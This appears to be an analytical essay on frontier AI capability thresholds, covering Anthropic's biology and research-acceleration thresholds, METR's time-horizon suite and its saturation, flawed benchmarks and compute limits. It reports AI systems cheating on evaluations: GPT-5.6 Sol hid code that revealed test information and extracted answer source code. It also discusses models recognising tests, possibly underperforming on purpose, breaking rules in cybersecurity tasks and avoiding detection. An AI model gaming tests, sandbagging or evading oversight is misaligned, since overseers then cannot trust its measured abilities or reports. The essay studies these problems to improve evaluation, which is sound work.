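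Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on the biology tests. It also shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and Anthropic thought these limited its ability to stand in for a scarce expert. This is a reasonable argument about one model, but if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it would have repeated the mistake with Opus 5.5.

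The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 shows more clearly what the testers look for. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes its description of an exercise in which teams used the model on a scenario about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

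However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 cited research that was only loosely relevant and overestimated how original its small variations were. It seems to save experts a lot of time without supplying the judgement that CB-2 requires. The feasibility score is more relevant, because a team that produces an unworkable plan in two days is no closer to a weapon. thezvi agreed that the model was below CB-2, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have put it above that threshold.

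The model may also have held back because it suspected a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Anthropic's safeguards are stricter than one would expect from its verdicts. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the weaker Opus 5. Vetted organisations can apply for access to Mythos. This arrangement resembles the plan for CB-2, which extends the ASL-3 safeguards to more uses. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the filters are just as robust.

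A capability threshold protects people only if the safeguards tied to it are running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that for 11 months Anthropic did not run its biological-weapons filters on exchanges between its models and contractors. Anthropic disclosed this itself in August 2026. Contractors are presumably less dangerous than the general public, but the company had correctly identified a risk and then failed to apply its own safeguards to one large group of conversations.

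### Why task tests and staff surveys gave way

Anthropic's early tests of research ability used separate tasks. In 2024, the standard was work that would take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025, the company set two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the first if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the second if it could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities.

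In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the first of these. It admitted that ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the release but thought the process was breaking down. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complained that by July the autonomy tests were saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

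Harder tasks would have helped only for a while. Research also involves choosing which experiments to run, noticing when a result is wrong and giving up on bad ideas. A model could complete every four-hour task in a test and still be unable to do any of these things over several months.

Anthropic could also ask its researchers, who see what the models do every day. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, some estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Someone who writes code in an hour rather than a day may still have to wait a week for the experiment to finish. Staff also disagreed about what the models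 could do. thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* notes that a survey about Claude Mythos showed an extreme gap between how many thought a given ability had already arrived and how many expected it within three months.

### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic now looks at the speed of progress itself. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the research threshold can be met in two ways. Either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI has dramatically accelerated progress. For the second, Anthropic must observe or expect this:

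current pace of progress ÷ fastest sustained pace without much help from AI ≥ 2

"Sustained" means over at least three generations of models. The pace must also be double what Anthropic would otherwise have expected, and automated research must plausibly be a substantial cause.

Doubling the pace is a demanding condition because it means fitting two years of gains into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the threshold requires that much in one year. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Researchers would probably have to become more than three times as productive, since doubling the effort rarely doubles the discoveries.

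The first wording, in version 3.0, was less clear. It referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic corrected this in April 2026 and revised the threshold again before August, when its *Risk Report* (2026) listed changes to the thresholds for AI research and new weapons.

This test's big advantage over the older ones is that it measures what Anthropic is worried about, progress so fast that every other danger arrives before anyone has prepared for it. It can't become saturated the way a set of tasks can. But it is slow, because several models have to appear before anyone can distinguish a new trend from one unusually good model. It also can't be applied to a single model before release, which is when most thresholds are needed for a decision.

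### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's published estimates rose quickly in the autumn of 2026, and METR's was higher still.

| Date in 2026 | Estimate or decision |
|---|---|
| July | Anthropic: Opus 5 does not cross the threshold |
| 1 September | Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 speeds up research in line with existing trends |
| 22 September | Anthropic: no sustained twofold acceleration from AI, in the card for Opus 5.5 |
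| By early November | Anthropic: progress is 1.7 times as fast, in the card for Haiku 5.5 |
| 5 November | METR: 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| 9 November | Anthropic: Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold, but this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic: the company has met the threshold, based on expected future models |

METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They examined data on training and computing power, interviewed staff and saw results for unreleased models. The figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's index of benchmark results and compares the year from October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's overall estimate was about 2, but it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

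METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because of the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi explains that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but the faster trend continues when the unreleased models are included.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

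The exact wording of the threshold therefore matters. Under the policy, the total acceleration has to reach twofold and AI has to be a substantial cause, so a total of 1.9 is just short. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic instead looked for a twofold acceleration "attributable" to AI, which is stricter. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. At that share, the total would have to reach about 2.3 to meet the stricter wording.

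METR's estimate also depends on the comparison period, and METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the fastest earlier pace was 20% higher than the one METR used, its estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. The estimate could instead be too low, because AI was already helping with some research before October 2025, so the earlier pace would overstate the speed of research without AI.

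Outsiders can't settle these questions. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to redact, but the public then has to trust METR's judgement on the central question.

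METR publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called the early warning threshold, although Anthropic had concluded in August that they had not. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its acceleration threshold.

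### Two answers in two days

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that Anthropic's statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, although they look contradictory. The first, in the system card, was about Mythos 5.2. The second, in an amended share prospectus, was about the company's overall progress and the models it expected to build. The policy allows for this because the threshold is met if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling.

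Zinner's reading is fair, but it shows a problem with putting this threshold in a system card. The threshold concerns the pace of a whole company's progress, while the card covers one model. Mythos 5.2 and the model after it may each add little to the speed of research, even while the company as a whole moves twice as fast. thezvi objected to the card's finding for a related reason. METR had tested an early version of a closely related model, and he thought the results ruled out a confident denial.

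Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plan at this level includes ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development that other AI systems search for problems, regular tests of its models' behaviour and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. Anthropic also plans to publish its progress and have at least one outside expert review it. The company had launched the security projects by April. It recommends much more for the whole industry, including strong evidence that even an insider with full access, up to the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

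### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic also publishes an automation index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

The index can move quite differently from the speedup measured by the acceleration threshold, though the two are easy to confuse. If 26% of the work took no time and the other 74% went no faster, the whole would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the overall speed, people would still have to do the remaining work about one and a half times as fast. This fits what staff told METR about research advancing mainly with AI as an assistant rather than through fully autonomous contributions.

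A high share could also have little effect. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for computing power, Claude could lead half the projects without the next model arriving much sooner. And a model might lead many small projects that nobody would have bothered with before, which would raise the share without saving anyone time.

The index is still useful as an early warning because Anthropic can update it every month without waiting for several generations of models. Its main weakness is that Claude rates itself. A newer Claude might apply a looser standard for what counts as leading, which would raise the index without any change in the work. Anthropic could check for this by having people outside the company rate a random sample of projects, and by having an old model and a new one rate the same month's projects.

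### Fixed tests or judgement

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the policy changed much more than these two thresholds. The introduction to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow the industry recommendations only where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

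| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A weapons threshold for help to state programmes; two separate thresholds for AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Fewer insider threats covered by ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Company plans separate from industry recommendations; public safety roadmaps and risk reports |
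| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer definition of doubled progress; explicit freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Narrower threshold for new weapons |

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that one cautious company can't make the world safe. If it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This could well be true, but every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will pause first.

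The case for judgement is stronger than the case for fixed tests. Anthropic's experience in 2024 shows how rigid rules can go wrong. Its first policy required tests that could show a model would stay safe through a sixfold increase in scale, but in one area the company had no method that could do this. It also finished one round of tests three days late because its staff wanted more time to bring out the models' full abilities. Meeting the deadline would have produced worse evidence. A fixed biology score would have been no better, since the laboratory trial suggests that written tests are a poor guide to what beginners can do.

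Anthropic now asks for a convincing overall argument that a model is safe, without specifying in advance which tests will decide this. It admits that developers may disagree about what counts as good evidence, and would prefer independent bodies to judge. Until such bodies exist, the company that profits from a release decides whether the argument is good enough. It can make that decision after seeing the test results, which setting a limit in advance was supposed to prevent.

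When a threshold is a matter of judgement, the burden of proof can also change without anyone announcing it. In 2025, Anthropic switched on safeguards for biology because it couldn't rule out that a model had reached the threshold. For AI research, it applied the opposite rule in September 2026, when it wrote that its measurements did not show a twofold acceleration. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would have been enough to count the research threshold as reached under the biology rule, because two is well inside it. If Anthropic required proof instead, the whole interval would have to lie above two, which might not happen for years, if ever.

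Anthropic could fix this by publishing, before each round of tests, which of these rules it will apply and what feasibility score in the biology exercise would make it treat a model as CB-2. It would keep its flexibility because it could still depart from those numbers for a good reason, but it would have to give the reason in public.

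## How METR's task suite was outgrown

Anthropic's tests of separate research tasks lost their value once its models could pass them. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. METR relies on this measure when judging whether a model could automate AI research or survive outside its developer's control. A time horizon has no maximum, unlike a test score, but METR can't reliably measure one longer than its longest tasks. Models reached that limit in March 2026, a year after METR introduced the measure.

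### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR first works out how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so successful attempts of one and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

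The model then makes six independent attempts at each task, with tools for acting on a computer. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^k)

The number k sets how steeply the curve falls. A model has a 50% chance of success on a task exactly as long as its horizon. If k is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon has the following chances of success.

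| Task length | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |

This model's 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon would be 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

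The shape of the curve matters most for long tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler pattern, in which a model runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 6% of four-hour tasks instead of 20%, and would almost never finish a 16-hour task. Two models with the same horizon could therefore differ greatly in how often they complete a dangerous project many times longer than that horizon.

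A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, so its chance on a particular two-hour task may be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

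### Reaching 16 hours

METR's tasks take people between one second and 16 hours, according to *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about 60 minutes, far below the length of the longest tasks. METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, but few of the new tasks were very long. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it needed much longer ones.

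In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. When METR added the model to its public chart in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

Only five of the 228 tasks take a person that long. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, including enough that the model fails. Suppose the horizon were estimated from those five tasks alone, treating each as 16 hours long and using the curve above with k at 1. A model that passed two of them would have a horizon of about 11 hours, compared with 24 hours if it passed three and 64 if it passed four. METR fits the curve to the whole suite, which makes the estimate more stable, but near the ceiling it still depends heavily on a few tasks.

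*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows METR's rule and omits models with horizons above 16 hours. It then extends the trend to tasks of 2,000 hours, almost seven doublings past the last reliable measurement. Omitting the strongest models while keeping weaker ones from the same months can make recent progress look slower than it was.

### The trend is firmer than the level

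On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a mathematical penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If horizons double every 89 days, that equals about a month of progress. This barely affected the overall trend, but a developer with a threshold at a fixed number of hours could still have acted a month too early.

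Errors in the human times can be larger. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR also averages only successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who failed would presumably have needed longer. Accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

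METR points to a bias in the other direction. Its contractors don't know the project beforehand, so they take longer than someone who already works on it. A two-hour task in the suite is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for an experienced employee.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's public data, finds that human time predicts difficulty well overall, but that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult. A model could pass through that range, almost four doublings of its time horizon, with a fairly modest improvement.

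These errors matter more for thresholds than for forecasts. Forecasters mainly need the rate of growth, which is the robust part of METR's work. A threshold at 40 hours depends on the level itself, and if measurements can be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, a model measured at 40 hours could have a true value anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

### How long a test lasts

The useful life of a suite follows from its ceiling and the speed of progress:

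useful life = doubling time × log2(ceiling ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings that remain. Going from 1 hour to 16 hours takes four doublings (2, 4, 8 and 16). A projection that starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release depends on which of METR's trends the planner uses.

| Doubling time | Period behind the estimate | Useful life | Predicted end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 27 months | June 2027 |
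| 131 days | Since 2023 | 17 months | August 2026 |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 12 months | February 2026 |

The suite actually lasted about 13 months, which implies a doubling time of at most about 97 days. The first estimate was the headline figure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method but noted that progress might have sped up since 2024. A planner who used that estimate would have expected the suite to last more than a year longer than it did. The two faster rates come from the analysis METR (2026) released with its larger suite, when most of the earlier suite's life had passed.

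The formula was more accurate over a short period. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January table. That left 1.6 doublings before the ceiling, which would take 141 days at the fast rate and put the date in mid-April 2026. METR evaluated Mythos Preview in March, a few weeks before that date.

Even a correct forecast gives only the latest date at which the suite could stop being useful. If the suite needs many tasks longer than the model's horizon, its practical ceiling is closer to 8 hours, since most of its tasks are shorter than that. That leaves three doublings, or about nine months at the fast rate. The suite stays useful for longer if the measure requires higher reliability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours, still two doublings below the 16-hour ceiling. A developer with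 a threshold based on the 80% horizon could have kept using the suite for several more months.

Another suite neared saturation even sooner than expected. *Think Fast* measured the length of tasks that models could do without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put OpenAI's September 2026 model at probably 15 to 40 minutes and close to saturation on the suite. The full range was wide, from 8 minutes to an hour, partly because few tasks were still hard enough to be informative.

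### Three horizons for one model

METR also had trouble using its suite to test a model that might have been below the ceiling. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard tools. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use for scoring. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

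| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The lowest and highest values are more than four and a half doublings apart. At one doubling every 89 days, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as 13 months of progress.

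None of the rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the usual rule put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest value was nearly seven working weeks.

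METR judged none of the three to be a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend. That was reasonable for Sol, but evaluators can't use a trend to detect a model that departs from it, and those are the models they most need a threshold to catch.

METR thinks the wording of a task and the prompts in the surrounding software can also change how often a model cheats. Rewording the rules and repairing the exploited tasks would therefore be better than choosing a scoring rule afterwards. But repairs take time, and METR already needs one or two weeks for an evaluation in which reviewers check suspicious runs by hand.

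### Saturation, faulty questions and better tools

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, was outgrown more quickly. The best model solved about 5% of its original 50 problems in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem that no AI had managed, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch declared the tier saturated, which means it cannot distinguish Astra from a much better later model.

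Some of that rise may have come from better questions. Epoch's June 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. A model gets no credit for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong, so early scores may have been too low.

Faulty questions also damaged SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those 138 were 27.6% of the set, so at least 16% of all the problems were faulty, and a model that solved everything correctly might score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores. If a developer used such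 a score as a trigger, as Magic did with another public programming test, bad tests could set it off too late or leaked answers could set it off too early.

On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, the harness made a large difference. A harness is the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

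The standard figure is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher one is more relevant to a capability threshold because a malicious user will choose the tools that work best.

Safety filters can lower a model's test score. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* describes GDPx, a November 2026 test of long professional tasks in 11 fields. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the test, said that filters had lowered both models' scores. Without the three fields where filters intervened, Astra came first.

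### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for than cheating, because it may leave no visible trace. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment, but this doesn't establish that Sol deliberately did worse.

A model could greatly shorten its measured horizon by deliberately failing a small share of runs. If it recognised METR's suite and failed one run in six on purpose, its real success rate would be 60% where METR measured 50%. On the earlier curve with k = 1, the measured horizon would be a third too short. If the model failed on purpose only on the longest tasks, the error could be larger, and the results would look like an ordinary lack of ability.

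METR has a similar concern about later models. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's bad behaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a future model misbehaves much less, it may be safer, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test can't show which is true without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

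### Longer tasks and real work

METR responded to the ceiling on 20 November 2026 by publishing new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

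These figures roughly fit the earlier ones. A 16-hour horizon in March, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach about 50 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra. But the agreement only weakly supports the new figures, because the March figure was a lower bound.

Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, so METR can't yet rely on models to design its next task suite. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. As with Anthropic's task tests, a developer who looked only at a model's time horizon could overestimate the model's value for AI research.

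Results from inside AI companies suggest a similar gap. Naam estimates from OpenAI's and Google's data that their models reach 80% success only on research tasks of about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively. He infers horizons 33 and 41 times as long for the same models from a general capability index. He concludes that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

Part of this gap is a difference in units. The company data concern people's own work, and an expert who knows a project may finish in one hour what takes METR's contractors up to ten. Even if the full factor of ten applied, a gap of three to four times would remain. Naam's figures also depend on an adjustment for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks, and the benchmark values he compares them with are inferred rather than measured by METR. Still, his main point seems right, since METR says that its tasks are much cleaner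 than most real work and has found that agents do worse on messy tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how the choice of success rate affects the trend. From March to October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Fitting METR's type of curve to these figures gives a rough comparison.

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks (rough fit) | March | October |
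|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this fit, the 50% horizon more than doubled, but the 80% horizon hardly moved. The curve is fitted to only two points, and the second row extrapolates it to much shorter tasks. If the pattern is real, it differs from METR's suite, where the two horizons have grown at similar rates. Agents would be finishing more long tasks while still failing many short ones, perhaps because of unclear instructions or faulty tools. They would then reach a threshold set at 50% reliability much sooner than one set at 80%, so a developer would have to decide how much reliability the threat model requires. An agent that can retry unnoticed may need a success rate of only 50% or less.

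However, company records can't replace tests. They become available only after staff have started using a model, and researchers may give better models harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. Outsiders can build their own tests from real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two models ranked highest on Epoch's general capability index. None met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee.

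### Keeping a test usable

Testers could add harder tasks, but the human work required rises quickly. Suppose a tester wants ten tasks at each new length and three successful human attempts at each task. Tasks of 32 hours would take 960 hours of work, 64-hour tasks 1,920, and 128-hour tasks 3,840. The total is more than three years of one person's working time, before counting failed attempts. This would extend the suite by three doublings, or about nine months at the 89-day rate. Each further doubling would take twice as much work as the one before and add only the same 89 days. A limit based on pretraining loss would avoid this work because it needs no human attempts.

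Estimating how long tasks take people is cheaper than measuring it, and METR's new suite uses estimates for its longest tasks. But estimates make the level less certain, and a threshold depends on the level. METR could reduce this uncertainty by timing people on a random sample of the long tasks and checking how far off the estimates were.

Low initial scores don't guarantee that a test will stay useful for long either. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was about 0.5% when it appeared in March 2026, and Astra reached 62.7% less than six months later. Scores on GDPx could also rise quickly, and SemiAnalysis plans to refresh it every three to six months.

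METR reduces leaks by keeping some tasks private and requiring anyone who hosts a model for these tests not to retain the data. Rotating the tasks also reduces leaks, but it makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and the rest needed different software or were too weak to matter. The new estimates generally fell within the intervals around the old ones, which is good evidence that the change hadn't distorted the measure. Developers could make such checks easier by keeping old models available to testers, and testers could keep a fixed group of private tasks from one edition to the next.

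Neither remedy stops models from cheating or from recognizing that they are being tested. In GDPx's alignment tests, models broke at least one rule in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts, even though the test was new. Testers need to read the transcripts, and some tests should look as much as possible like ordinary use.

An early warning level gives the developer time, provided that it is far enough below the threshold. The fraction depends on how long the safeguards take to build:

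early warning level = threshold ÷ 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time)

If preparation takes six months and horizons double every 207 days, the warning should come at about 54% of the threshold. If they double every 89 days, it should come at 24%, so a developer with a 40-hour threshold would start preparing when the horizon is less than 10 hours. The developer also needs a task suite that extends well beyond 40 hours, because estimates become more uncertain near the suite's ceiling. Even under METR's usual rule, the upper end of Sol's interval was three and a half times the central estimate.

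Human comparison groups need repeating as well. In an uplift study, the results of both groups can change as tools and training improve. Time horizons need a fixed definition of the human worker, including whether that person may use AI. If contractors in later rounds used AI without reporting it, their times would fall, and the same model would appear to have a shorter horizon. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may also have done the harder tasks, which nobody can check from METR's public data. That could distort even the doubling time, so METR should have some of the same people attempt tasks across the whole range of difficulty.

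An expiry date would make it explicit that a test goes out of date. METR did something similar in November 2025, when it limited its low-risk judgement of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to roughly the next six months, provided that progress stayed on trend. The model's horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. At the 89-day rate, models would have reached the suite's ceiling in about seven and a half months starting from the central figure, or just over four months starting from the top of the interval. The shorter estimate ends in late March 2026, the month METR tested Mythos Preview.

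A developer should therefore calculate the expiry date from the top of the interval and the shortest plausible doubling time, and bring it forward if testers find leaked questions, a much better harness or widespread cheating. After that date, an old result can't rule out that a new model has crossed the threshold, so the developer should keep the stronger safeguards in place until it has a test that can.

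## Limits based on pretraining loss instead of benchmarks

A developer can avoid building ever longer tasks by limiting a general property of the model that it can measure without any tasks. The first such property used in law was training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and gives developers of such models extra duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

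Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take. An outsider can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites a leak suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each chip can do at most about 3 × 10^14 operations a second. If OpenAI got a third of that, training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU threshold.

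Fixed compute limits become less effective as developers find ways to do more with the same compute. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 model with 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. By then, an equally dangerous model would be well below the EU threshold.

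Compute can also rank models in the wrong order. According to Epoch estimates reported by Transformer, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, although many people had found GPT-4.5 disappointing. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Developers then post-train it, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Total compute therefore adds together operations with very different effects.

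### How loss and perplexity work

Pretraining loss measures what the compute achieved. The tester gives a model some text it has not seen before and records the probability it assigned to each actual next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

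perplexity = e^loss

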